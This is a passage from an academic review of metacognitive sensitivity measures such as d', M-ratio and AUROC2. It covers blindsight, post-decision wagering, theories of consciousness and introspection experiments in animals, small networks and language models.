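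The table includes results from two other studies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested versions of Gemma 3 27B, and *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The Qwen figures are average probabilities of answering "yes", treated here as rates.

| Model | Hits | False alarms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0% | about 1.7 |
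| Gemma before post-training | about 40% | 42% | about 0 |
| Gemma after post-training | 11% | 0% | undefined |
| Gemma with refusal suppressed | 64% | 7% | 1.8 |
| Qwen with a short prompt | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Qwen with a document about introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.2 |

Hit rates alone would be misleading here. Before post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant, Gemma answered "yes" on about 40% of trials whether or not there was an injection. Suppressing the activity linked to refusing requests raised the hit rate from 11% to 64%, but much of this increase could reflect a more lenient criterion. If the true false-alarm rate was 0.1% before suppression, d' was about 1.8 both before and after. In Qwen, by contrast, a document explaining how models might detect injections raised d' considerably, though the same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate.

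Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the injection before asking about it, so the model had to rely on traces left in its processing of the earlier text. With the document, the model's choices from a list of nine concepts also carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected.

An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and found that it explained the whole effect in Llama 3.1 8B. But Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did not answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Qwen's answers to simple factual questions also hardly changed, although "yes" became up to 26 percentage points more likely on questions that people often get wrong.

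*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced how Gemma detects injections. After an injection, many features (patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of content) become more active and together suppress a smaller set of "gate" features, which normally push the model to answer "no". When the researchers reset the gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their suppressed level without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25% of trials. Detecting an injection and naming the injected concept relied on largely different parts of the model.

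This mechanism may only detect that something is unusual. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that Singh and colleagues argue the results are consistent with general anomaly detection and ask for evidence of a second process that monitors the first. In response, the paper argues that noticing an internal change can still count as introspection if the model's report depends on that change and isn't a direct translation of it into words.

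Detecting an injected concept differs from having informative confidence in an answer. The experimenter can check a report of an injection against a known change inside the model, but whether an answer is correct depends on the world. Errors also may not cause unusual activity. A model that has learned a common misconception may process it just as it processes a fact, so it could detect every injected concept and still be equally confident in its right and wrong answers. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence of a link, finding that the components that detect anomalies also help models report signals that arise naturally. To connect this ability to metacognitive sensitivity, researchers would need to show that disabling the same components lowers AUROC2 on ordinary questions without changing accuracy.

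## Metacognitive scores as a test of human awareness

Psychologists also use the relation between confidence and accuracy to test whether people are conscious of what they know. They argue that someone who consciously knows something can usually tell that they know it. So if a person distinguishes two stimuli better than chance but is no more confident when right than when wrong, their knowledge would be unconscious. This is the zero-correlation criterion, which Zoltan Dienes and colleagues proposed in 1995.

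They also proposed a guessing criterion, which counts knowledge as unconscious if people perform above chance when they say they are guessing. *Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) describes many experiments in which people do so. But the ideal observer with a d' of 1 and confidence cut-offs at ±1 would also meet this criterion. It gives low confidence on 62% of trials and is right on 61% of those, although its ratings use all of its evidence. People who say they are guessing may therefore mean only that their evidence fell short of a personal standard.

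This problem affects the zero-correlation criterion less, because the criterion compares confidence in correct answers with confidence in errors, and caution lowers both. Kunimoto, Miller and Pashler's experiments on subliminal perception seemed to show by this criterion that healthy people can discriminate stimuli without awareness, but their measure, a', varies with response bias.

Showing that confidence is unrelated to accuracy is also hard when people perform close to chance. An unbiased ideal observer that gets 60% of answers right has an AUROC2 of only about 0.58, even with a continuous confidence scale. With 200 trials, the standard error would be about 0.04, so a researcher would miss the relation roughly half the time.

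### Betting and blindsight

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can locate or identify stimuli there far better than chance. This is called blindsight. One such patient, GY, who was injured in a car accident, has taken part in many experiments.

In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey tested GY's awareness with post-decision wagering, the human version of the betting tasks used with monkeys. GY said whether a faint grating was present, then bet a small or large amount on his answer, winning that amount if he was right and losing it if he was wrong. In *Post-decision wagering*, Persaud (2009) argues that money motivates people to reveal what they know, and that betting avoids words such as "aware" and "confident", which people interpret differently.

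Gains and losses are equal, as in Nicholson and colleagues' gambling task, so anyone who thinks they are even slightly better than chance should always make the large bet. Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness* reports that GY was right on 70% of trials but made the large bet on only 48% of his correct answers. He made the large bet when he could consciously see the stimulus.

Persaud and colleagues took the 48% as evidence that GY was unaware of the grating, since it was not above 50%. But 50% is not chance level here. A cautious person might bet high after 20% of correct answers and 2% of errors, which would show considerable metacognitive sensitivity. The 48% is informative only when compared with how often GY bet high after errors.

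Persaud and colleagues' second experiment shows why this comparison matters. It used artificial grammar learning, in which people memorise strings of letters and then judge whether new strings follow the same hidden rules. Participants were right 81% of the time. They bet high after 45% of correct answers and 32% of errors. These figures imply that 86% of their high bets and 78% of their low bets were on correct answers.

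Their bets therefore tracked their accuracy, which Dienes and Seth point out indicates some conscious knowledge under the zero-correlation criterion. But the bets tracked accuracy much less closely than they could have. If an unbiased ideal observer with the same accuracy bet high after 32% of errors, it would bet high after about 72% of correct answers.

### Fear of losing

Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher objected that people may bet low because they dislike losses. Someone who believes they are guessing expects to break even whatever they bet, so the average payoff gives them no reason to prefer the small bet. If they choose it anyway, an obvious possible explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

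Suppose a loss feels λ times as important as a gain of the same size. If q is the probability of being right, the large bet is then more attractive only if

q > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the threshold is the original 50%. In an experiment in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (Fleming and Dolan, 2010), the average estimate of λ was 2.74, which would raise the threshold to about 73%. If GY had been equally averse to losses and had known that he was right 70% of the time, but not on which trials, he would have had good reason to bet low every time.

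Fleming and Dolan had 13 people judge whether briefly flashed letters formed a word, then bet on their answers. The small bet was always 50p, and the large one varied from £1 to £10. As the large bet grew, participants chose it less often after correct answers, although their d' did not change. They would have seemed less aware of the same words, by the measure applied to GY, because more money was at stake.

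Most of this change came from stricter cut-offs for betting. But for the faintest words, type 2 d' fell from 0.91 with the £1 bet to 0.50 with the £10 bet. Stricter cut-offs should have raised type 2 d' slightly, so high stakes may also have made people worse at judging their own answers.

Dienes and Seth compared betting with ordinary confidence reports in artificial grammar learning. Forty students bet one or two sweets on each answer, and 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Accuracy was 10.5 percentage points higher for large bets than for small ones, and 15.2 points higher for "sure" than for "guess". The difference between the methods was not significant, but the data ruled out any large advantage for betting.

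Students who were more willing to pay for a lottery ticket also had higher type 2 d' scores when they bet (a correlation of 0.52), but not when they reported their confidence. Wagering therefore partly measured attitudes to risk. In the Iowa gambling task, people gradually learn to prefer the more profitable decks of cards but take much longer to bet heavily on them. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* found that risk aversion explained part of this delay, but not all of it.

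Dienes and Seth removed the fear of losing by giving another 30 students two ways to win a sweet, with no loss if they were wrong. The students could rely on their answer about the grammar or on a random draw from two cards. They chose the cards on 28% of trials, but their answers on those trials were still right 58% of the time, compared with 75% on the rest.

This is better evidence of unconscious knowledge than a verbal report of guessing, because the students gave up a real advantage. But it doesn't entirely remove the problem of personal standards. The instructions were to choose the cards if the choice seemed to make no difference. A student with a faint sense of being right, who thought it too weak to matter, would also have chosen the cards.

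### A strict criterion in blindsight

Colin Clifford and colleagues showed that a signal detection model could reproduce GY's bets even if his answers and bets relied on the same evidence. Persaud replied that GY would then have used this evidence well in his answers but poorly in his bets, which is hard to explain unless he was unaware of it. Loss aversion is another possible explanation for this difference.

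Ko and Lau (2012), in *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight*, observe that blindsight patients use an unusually strict criterion for reporting a stimulus and have low confidence in their discriminations, and that this confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. They attribute these features to a failure of metacognition, in which the brain does not adjust to its weakened visual signals.

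For example, suppose the evidence averages 0 when there is no stimulus and 4 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1. A person who reports a stimulus whenever the evidence exceeds 2 will be right 98% of the time. If brain damage lowers the average for a stimulus from 4 to 1 but the criterion stays at 2, the person will report only 16% of stimuli and deny seeing the rest. But d' is still 1, so when forced to choose which of two intervals contained a stimulus, the person can be right on 76% of trials.

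Outdated confidence cut-offs could also produce a near-zero relation between confidence and accuracy. If this person reports high confidence in seeing something only when the evidence exceeds 4, they will do so on only about one in 700 trials with a stimulus. Their ratings will hardly vary, so the ratings will barely distinguish correct answers from errors, even though the evidence could.

A strict criterion cannot explain everything about blindsight. In this example, d' is the same whether the person reports the presence of a stimulus or chooses between two alternatives. *The nature of blindsight* reports that patients are more sensitive in forced-choice discrimination than in yes-or-no detection, even after correction for the difference between the tasks. Some of the information that guides their choices therefore seems to be unavailable when they report whether anything was there. GY could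 also give the correct answer but fell to chance when he had to give the opposite, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left.

The other objection, made in *Deflating inflation*, is that Ko and Lau give no argument for treating criteria and confidence ratings as evidence of what patients see. Ko and Lau wanted to explain the loss of conscious vision, but because experience is hard to define formally, they modelled patterns of behaviour that presumably reflect it. A patient may have poor confidence because vision is absent, or may have some degraded vision and be too cautious to report it. Fleming considers it plausible that damage to one process impairs both metacognition and visual experience, in which case the two would usually fail together even though they are different things.

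### Masked stimuli

Experiments with healthy people have one advantage as tests of unconscious perception, because researchers can run thousands of trials. *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (Peters and Lau, 2015) reports an informal survey in which 94% of respondents believed in subliminal perception, but 64% thought that nobody had convincingly demonstrated it. Some early reports of blindsight in healthy people failed to replicate.

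Peters and Lau designed an experiment without a confidence scale. Each trial had two intervals. One contained a tilted grating for 33 to 40 milliseconds, with visual noise before and after it to make it hard to see. The other had a blank in place of the grating. Participants judged the tilt in both intervals and chose which judgment to bet on. Nine people completed 2,600 trials each, and three of them then did a second version with feedback.

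If people can perceive unconsciously, some gratings should be faint enough that participants judge the tilt better than chance but bet on the blank interval as often as on the grating, because judging either would feel the same. Peters and Lau found no sign of this. As soon as participants could discriminate the tilt, they also bet on the grating more than half the time.

When participants got 75% of tilts right, they bet on the interval with the grating only 69% of the time. An ideal observer would show the same gap, because noise in either interval can spoil the bet but noise in only one can spoil the tilt judgment. Without the ideal observer model, researchers could easily have mistaken the gap for evidence of unconscious perception.

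When participants judged the grating's tilt incorrectly, they bet on the grating interval only about half the time, even at high contrast. This suggests that they were not simply betting on whichever interval seemed to contain something. A control study that asked which interval was more visible, instead of which judgment was more likely to be right, had similar results.

There is strong evidence against a large gap between performance and awareness, but it does not show that introspection is perfect. Peters and Lau compared the ideal observer with versions that added noise to the bets. The ideal observer explained 56.5% of the variance on average, and a version with a little noise explained 56.3%. In 3 of the 12 datasets, some noise improved the fit. The results also concern one kind of judgment and do not rule out subliminal priming, in which an unseen stimulus speeds up the response to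 a later one.

### Confidence that tracks accuracy at chance

Under the zero-correlation criterion, a relation between confidence and accuracy counts as a sign of conscious knowledge. That inference fails if the relation can arise without any knowledge, or when the metacognitive monitoring is itself unconscious.

*Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) reports the first case. It analyses artificial grammar experiments with 450 students to find people who had not learned to tell the grammars apart. Scott and colleagues selected those with a d' of 0 or less on the first 75% of test trials, then examined the remaining 25%, because selecting people by their overall score would have included some who had learned but were unlucky.

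The 33 people selected still performed at chance on the later trials, with an average d' of −0.06, but their confidence predicted which answers were right. Their type 2 d' was 0.23, about the same as that of the 165 people who had learned the grammar, and their average meta-d' was 1.10. Scott and colleagues call this blind insight because it is the reverse of blindsight.

The standard signal detection model cannot produce this result, because it allows no metacognitive sensitivity when d' is 0. Participants must have based their confidence ratings on additional information or used the same information differently.

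Oddly, participants were right on 50% of answers given with some confidence and only 42% of those they called guesses. They seem to have had doubts about some of their errors, perhaps because a monitoring process detected a problem after they had answered, but they were not good at recognising correct answers. Accidental key presses don't seem to explain these doubts, because confident answers should then have been right at least 58% of the time.

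Scott and colleagues used simulations to rule out two other explanations. If one kind of string had produced more variable evidence than the other, a type 2 d' this high would have occurred only 1% of the time. If participants' criterion had varied from trial to trial and hidden a real ability to discriminate, a d' this low would have occurred only 0.2% of the time.

Even so, the result needs replication. The tests had 60 or 64 trials, so the final quarter gave only 15 or 16 per person, and the evidence for the main result was modest (p = 0.028). Blind insight shows that confidence can track accuracy without conscious knowledge of the grammar, since these participants apparently had no usable knowledge of it. It does not show that people can monitor themselves unconsciously, because nobody knows whether the participants were aware of a reason for their doubts.

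Research on error detection addresses unconscious monitoring more directly. In 2013, Lucie Charles and colleagues briefly showed people a masked digit and recorded their brain activity as they responded. When participants said they had not seen the digit, they still recognised their errors better than chance. The error-related negativity, a brain signal that normally follows a mistake within about a tenth of a second, appeared only when they had seen the digit. *Metacognition* notes that people can also adjust their behaviour after an error without reporting that they made one.

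Peters and Lau dispute the interpretation of such experiments. Participants who say they did not see a digit may mean it was faint compared with the others. If so, they had some conscious experience to base their error judgments on. The two-interval method could test this by comparing masked digits with blanks.

### Confidence and visibility

Confidence that a decision is right differs from visibility, which is how clearly something appeared. A person may see a patch clearly but be unsure of its tilt because it is almost vertical. They may also see almost nothing but be confident of the tilt because they know that most patches tilt clockwise. Anil Seth makes a similar point about bets in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*.

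Researchers can ask participants directly how visible a stimulus was. The Perceptual Awareness Scale has four levels: "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". Its developers based them on how participants spontaneously described their experience. *Seeing without Seeing* used the scale with a blindsight patient, GR, and concluded that GR had degraded conscious vision, which a choice between "seen" and "not seen" might have hidden. *Measuring consciousness* (Sandberg et al., 2010) compared the scale with confidence ratings and bets in a masked identification task, and found that the scale's ratings were the most closely related to performance.

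In three experiments published in 2015, Jachs and colleagues asked people to judge the tilt of patches and to rate both their confidence in each answer and their awareness of the patch. Type 1 sensitivity was much higher when participants reported greater awareness, but metacognitive sensitivity changed far less. If people can judge whether their answers are correct almost as well when they report little awareness, a metacognitive score is a poor guide to how much they saw.

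In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) tested whether confidence can change while experience stays the same. Participants saw a line for half a second. They then either judged whether it was longer or shorter than a reference line and reported high or low confidence, or adjusted another line to match its length. They learned which task they had to do only after the line disappeared, so they could not look at it differently for each task.

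The experimenters biased judgments towards "long" or "short" in one of three ways. Some participants saw the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make lines look longer or shorter. Others learned that one answer was correct three times as often as the other, or that one kind of error lost them five times as many points as the other. The table shows the effect of each bias as Cohen's d. For confidence, this is the effect on the line length at which participants were least confident. Where there are two values, the first is for confidence reported together with the judgment and the second for confidence reported afterwards.

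| Source of bias | Judgments | Reproduced length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion | 0.79, 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.74, 0.81 |
| Frequency of each answer | 1.16, 1.19 | 0.02 | 0.45, 0.57 |
| Cost of errors | 1.72, 1.51 | −0.09 | 0.61, 0.42 |

All three biases changed participants' judgments and confidence, but only the illusion changed the length they reproduced. Context and earlier trials can also affect reproduction, so it is an imperfect measure of experience. But for it to mislead here, another influence would have had to cancel a real change in experience in both of the other conditions.

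The frequency effect makes sense if confidence means the probability of being right, because an ambiguous line probably is long when long lines are more common. The cost effect is harder to justify because penalties do not change which answer is correct. Both effects follow if confidence depends on distance from the type 1 criterion, since anything that moves the criterion also moves the point of least confidence. The two non-perceptual biases affected judgments more than confidence, while the illusion affected confidence more than judgments, so comparing the size of the effect on judgments with the size of the effect on confidence may help identify perceptual changes.

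M-ratios did not solve the problem. With the illusion, M-ratios were about the same whether lines looked longer or shorter than they really were. But when participants gave their judgment and confidence together, M-ratios were clearly higher if long lines were common than if short lines were. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues had expected no difference and have no explanation for it.

Illusions also show a deeper problem with using these scores to study experience. A participant who confidently reports that one line looks longer may be describing their experience accurately, but the experimenter scores the answer against the lines' physical lengths and counts it as a high-confidence error.

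### Bias as evidence of awareness

Measures of metacognitive sensitivity are designed to exclude bias, but researchers may need to explain some of that bias to explain awareness. Suppose two people have the same d' and an M-ratio of 1, but one reports seeing the stimulus on 90% of trials and the other on 5%. Their identical scores are appropriate if they only use the word "seeing" differently. But if the second person really has fewer visual experiences, the scores don't reflect the most important difference between them.

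In a 2006 experiment, Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham used metacontrast masking, in which a second shape, the mask, appears around where the target was and makes the target harder to see. At two different delays between target and mask, participants identified the target equally well but reported different levels of awareness. Lau and Passingham called this relative blindsight.

Jannati and Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, replicated the difference but attributed it to a change in criterion. Such a change could explain the reports, but it would not show whether experience changed. People might report fewer stimuli because they interpret the question more strictly or because they consciously experience fewer of them. Either would raise c, the measure of criterion in signal detection theory.

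Changing the question can help separate these possibilities. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* reports that GY strongly tended to answer "no" when asked whether a stimulus was present, but lost this tendency when told to guess if he was unsure. His "no" therefore did not mean that he had no information. He may have had a faint visual experience he considered too weak to report, or a non-visual hunch, and either would have let him guess correctly.

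## What a score can show about awareness in animals and AI

Researchers can compare a person's metacognitive score with what the person says they experienced. GY's bets attracted attention because he also said he saw nothing in part of his visual field. Monkeys cannot describe their experience, and language models can fluently describe experience whether or not they have any. For both, inferring awareness from a good score takes four steps, and the inference fails if any step fails.

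| Step | What it requires | Evidence from animals | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is sound | Enough trials, correct marking, and allowance for bias and type 1 performance | M-ratios for a few macaques | M-ratios on two-choice tasks |
| Public cues don't explain it | Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones when the questions are equally hard | Rats wait longer after correct choices than after errors on the same odour mixture | Token probabilities predict accuracy among visual trials of similar strength |
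| An internal signal about the agent's own processing drives it | An intervention that changes confidence but not the answers | Silencing part of the orbitofrontal cortex makes rats' waits less informative | Steering changes how often a model abstains, perhaps only by making that option less attractive |
| Such monitoring is conscious, or is evidence of consciousness | A theory of consciousness | No agreed theory | No agreed theory |

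Lindsey counts a model's report about itself as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, doesn't come from reading the model's own earlier output, and draws on an internal representation of that state. A model doesn't meet the last condition if weak evidence simply makes hesitant words more likely, because it then expresses its state without representing it. Lindsey's experiments with injected concepts provide only indirect evidence of such a representation.

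Comstock (2019) argues that metacognition is always conscious, since it is hard to see how someone could think about their own thoughts without being conscious of doing so. If that is right, no separate theory is needed to connect metacognition to consciousness. Deliberate reflection may always be conscious, but a score can't distinguish it from an automatic signal, and people can detect some of their errors on stimuli they say they did not see.

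### What theories of consciousness say about confidence

Higher-order theories give metacognition the largest role. They hold that a mental state is conscious only if the agent is aware of being in it, usually because the agent represents itself as being in it. If they are right, an agent that does not monitor itself in any way has no conscious states.

Confidence may be the wrong kind of self-monitoring to show awareness. In *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*, Shea and Frith contrast being told only that John feels unsure with being told that he is certain Tehran is Iran's capital. Both statements describe John's state of mind, but only the second includes what he believes. In traditional higher-order theories, awareness requires a representation of the second kind, such as "I am seeing a red dot". A confidence signal can be just a number attached to an answer. An agent could therefore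 have an M-ratio of 1 without any of the representations these theories require, or have them and still be bad at judging whether its answers are right.

Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory is a higher-order theory with a closer link to confidence. Neurons that respond to faces also fire because of random noise, memory and expectation, so the brain needs a way to tell which signals reflect the world. Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, calls this mechanism the discriminator. It probably combines several cues, including how far a signal rises above the usual noise and whether the signal changes with the person's intentions. It outputs a pointer, which gives the signal's location without copying the signal, and a verdict on whether the signal reflects the world right now. In this theory, a person consciously sees a red dot when the discriminator sends a pointer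 to the dot's signal to the system that forms beliefs.

Michel suggests that the brain may reuse some of the discriminator's computations for confidence ratings. If so, signals that never reach the discriminator could not affect confidence either, and good metacognition about a stimulus would be evidence that the subject consciously perceived it. Morales and Lau similarly argue that confidence may be a valuable way to study consciousness.

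Michel presents the reuse of these computations as speculative, and the discriminator's verdict, unlike confidence, doesn't depend on a person's other beliefs. Someone who learns that there is no red dot will still feel inclined to believe there is one, but their confidence that it is present should fall as soon as they trust the information. A rating that reflects everything the agent knows is therefore at best an indirect measure of the discriminator, and a quiz question may not involve the discriminator at all.

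In global workspace theory, information is conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as reasoning, planning and speech. Many researchers treat this availability as separate from metacognition, but Shea and Frith argue that a workspace works well only if the information in it comes with a level of confidence. For example, someone deciding whether to buy a chocolate bar for a nephew with a nut allergy has to combine what they see, what they remember and how much they would regret a mistake. These come from different systems, and confidence gives a common scale for weighing them.

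One hypothesis is that everything in the workspace carries some measure of confidence. One piece of evidence is that people's metacognitive efficiency in a perceptual task falls when they also have to manipulate unrelated items in memory, but not when they only have to hold them there.

The hypothesis doesn't justify inferring a workspace from confidence, because Shea and Frith accept that unconscious representations often carry confidence too. Suppose someone gives a system a 10% chance of having a workspace, and thinks that all systems with a workspace and 60% of those without one have informative confidence. Finding informative confidence in the system should then raise that estimate only to about 16%.

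On other theories, a score shows even less about consciousness. Recurrent processing theory, a first-order theory, links consciousness to signals that feed back through the system instead of only passing forward, and doesn't require the system to monitor itself. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a system's intrinsic cause-effect structure. Two machines could give the same answers and ratings on every trial, and so have the same M-ratio, but have different internal structures. One might then be conscious and the other not.

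Researchers cannot yet choose between these theories. Mudrik et al. (2025) report a debate among proponents of five of them and conclude that the field has not yet settled on one.

### Metacognition as an indicator for AI

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a way to assess AI systems for consciousness without choosing a single theory. They derived fourteen properties to look for in a system from several theories, including the higher-order, workspace and recurrent processing theories (*When Should We Protect AI?*, 2026). The more of these properties a system has, the more seriously people should take the possibility that it is conscious.

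The list assumes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Butlin and colleagues adopt this as a working hypothesis because it lets researchers check a system's architecture against each theory.

One indicator, HOT-2, comes from perceptual reality monitoring theory. *Searching for phenomenal consciousness in LLMs* words it as "Metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise". A related indicator, HOT-3, requires a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions that uses metacognitive monitoring to update those beliefs.

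Butlin, Long and colleagues have since developed the approach in a journal paper printed in 2026. They recommend using the indicators to adjust one's estimate of how likely a system is to be conscious. *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* (Butlin, Bayne and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of systems that imitate signs of consciousness.

An M-ratio from a question-answering task does not show that a model meets HOT-2. GPT-5 had an M-ratio of 0.87 when it judged whether sentences came from speech or writing. Its confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but it did not have to decide whether its representation of a sentence came from the prompt or from noise in its own processing. An M-ratio also describes only how ratings relate to correctness, not the mechanism that HOT-2 requires.

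*Searching for phenomenal consciousness in LLMs* reaches a similar conclusion about calibration, since a model can be well calibrated using only general knowledge of which questions are hard. Showing that a model meets HOT-2 would require evidence that it judges the reliability of its internal signals at least partly by accessing them directly.

The post therefore proposes an experiment that alters a model's abilities and tests whether its confidence changes to match. One commenter pointed out that a model made worse at everything could stay calibrated just by lowering its confidence on every question. Measuring sensitivity instead would avoid this problem, because a uniform drop in confidence doesn't affect sensitivity. The alteration should also make the model better at some questions and worse at others, so that the old pattern of difficulty no longer predicts its mistakes.

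One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to what HOT-2 describes. While a model read a sentence, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept into its activations at the same positions in the text. Claude Opus 4.1 could repeat the sentence correctly and name the injected "thought", and all the models tested did better than chance. They could therefore distinguish some internally generated content from what they had read. But Lindsey asked about the text and the thought separately, so the models did not have to determine which signals were real.

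For a closer test, experimenters could show faint patterns and blank images to a model that can process images, add noise to its activations on some trials, and ask whether each image contained a pattern. If the model's confidence fell as the internal noise increased, even when the image and its accuracy stayed the same, that would be evidence of the monitoring HOT-2 requires.

Researchers have also tested HOT-3. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's internal representations as beliefs and its final answers as actions. Models learned from examples to predict which of their internal beliefs was dominant, and the paper presents this as support for metacognitive monitoring. The result depends heavily on counting those representations as beliefs. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) assesses language models against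 a broader set of indicators. It finds some genuine but rudimentary self-modelling and only indirect evidence that they model their own processing.

### Small networks that bet on their answers

Very simple systems can also produce informative confidence. In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) built neural networks to simulate the betting experiments of Persaud and colleagues, including those with GY.

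Each simulation of blindsight used two connected networks. The first learned to reproduce an input pattern that represented a stimulus at some position, and its most active output unit gave the answer. In the second, a layer of comparators subtracted each output of the first network from the matching input. These differences fed into two units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. In training, the second network learned to bet high when the first was right and low when the first was wrong.

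Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 such pairs, then tested them on the original patterns and on noisier versions, which represented stimuli in GY's blind field. The betting rates and AUROC2 values in the table are calculated from the percentages they report for the networks and GY.

| | Networks, noisy | GY, faint | Networks, clear | GY, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 74% | 80% | 90% |
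| Large bets after correct answers | 37% | 16% | 63% | 80% |
| Large bets after errors | 9% | 23% | 23% | 20% |
| AUROC2, two levels | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Noise barely affected the networks' accuracy but made them bet high much less often. Pasquali and colleagues counted a bet as advantageous if it was large after a correct answer or small after an error. With noisy patterns, 48.5% of bets were advantageous, which the researchers treated as chance level and a good match to GY.

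But chance level here is 39%, the share of bets that would have been advantageous if the networks had bet high just as rarely but without regard to accuracy. It wasn't 50% in Persaud's analysis of GY's bets either. The networks' bets carried a good deal of information about their accuracy, since 94% of the large bets and 72% of the small ones followed correct answers. For GY the figures were 67% and 76%, so he was, if anything, slightly less likely to be right when he bet high. The networks matched GY's accuracy and his reluctance to bet high, but they showed metacognitive sensitivity that he lacked.

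A later model came closer. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* trained 100 deep networks to classify images and predict how likely they were to be right. The researchers reduced activity in the first layer to 1% of its normal level to imitate damage to the visual cortex. Type 1 d' remained high, but meta-d' fell to about zero. They chose new confidence cut-offs after the damage, so outdated cut-offs cannot explain the result.

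These networks based both their answers and their confidence on the same internal variable, without a separate monitor. Confidence reflected how far that variable was from the point of indecision. Adding noise to the last hidden layer lowered meta-d' more than d', so an intervention that mainly affects confidence does not prove that a separate system produces it. But simulated damage to the same layer did not reproduce the findings in which only confidence suffers, such as the one in rats, so those findings remain better evidence of a distinct step.

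Pasquali and colleagues see their second network as a basic mechanism of metacognition. The first network contains knowledge about the stimuli but can use it only to produce answers. The second makes the quality of that knowledge available for another purpose. The researchers suggest that this is the core of higher-order thought theory. But they state that the networks are not conscious in any sense, and they don't claim that the mechanism is sufficient or even necessary for awareness. In the later paper *Learning to be conscious*, Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues add that a conscious agent must have learned to care about some of its states more than others.

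On a more sceptical reading, the networks show that even a very simple system can score well. If nobody thinks that a few layers of simulated units are conscious, informative bets cannot be sufficient for consciousness. Higher-order theorists then have to explain what the networks lack. According to perceptual reality monitoring, they lack a check on whether the input reflects the world and a connection to a system that forms beliefs. Their comparators only check whether the first network's output matches its input.

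The same point applies to some of the best behavioural evidence from animals. In another simulation, Pasquali and colleagues trained the second network on random patterns. They then reset the first network, trained it on strings of letters from an artificial grammar and left the second unchanged. After a short training period, the pair got 72% of answers right and bet high after 51% of correct answers and 30% of errors. The betting had transferred to new material, as monkeys' betting does. *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* describes a network that, like monkeys, opts out more often when moving dots are hard to judge.

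Artificial systems can help validate the scores even if they provide little evidence about consciousness. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave an agent a component that represents its own internal state, then removed the component without retraining the agent. The paper reports that the agent's metacognition depended on this component. An experiment like this can show whether AUROC2 detects a monitor that researchers know is there, a test they cannot do in animals.

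### Equal scores in animals and language models

Suppose a macaque and a language model both have an M-ratio of 0.8 on suitable two-choice tasks, and tests have ruled out public cues and found an internal signal in both. Whether these results are equally good evidence of consciousness in each depends mostly on what else people know about macaques and language models.

Researchers know a great deal about macaques besides their M-ratios, which are only a small part of the case for awareness. Monkeys and people inherited similar brains from common ancestors, and interfering with the prefrontal cortex has disrupted metacognition in some studies of both. People are conscious and monitor their own performance. If a monkey monitors its performance with the same brain areas, the simplest explanation is that the process resembles the human one in other ways too. This argument is weaker for jays and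 honeybees, which have no prefrontal cortex.

Monkeys and people make similar mistakes when judging their own performance, which strengthens the case for awareness in monkeys. People are more confident in answers that come to mind quickly, even when speed is misleading. Subias and colleagues describe evidence that monkeys also misjudge their performance because of indirect cues, such as how similar two stimuli are. Monkeys weren't taught to make these errors, so the resemblance suggests a shared mechanism. A language model with the same biases, however, may have learned them from human writing.

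This is an example of the mimicry argument in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026). When people build a system to imitate the outward signs of consciousness, the imitation explains those signs, so they are poor evidence that the system is conscious. Ackerman makes the related point that language models, trained on vast amounts of human text, can draw on other people's introspection to produce convincing introspective reports.

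Mimicry explains some parts of a score better than others. Human text can teach a model to say "I'm fairly sure", to prefer numbers such as 95, and to be less confident about obscure facts. But text written before a model existed contains no record of that model's particular mistakes. If the model's confidence identifies errors that similar models don't make, it must have another source of information, such as an internal signal or later training on its own right and wrong answers. The part of the score that depends on individual mistakes is therefore the most interesting, but the evidence for it is weak so far.

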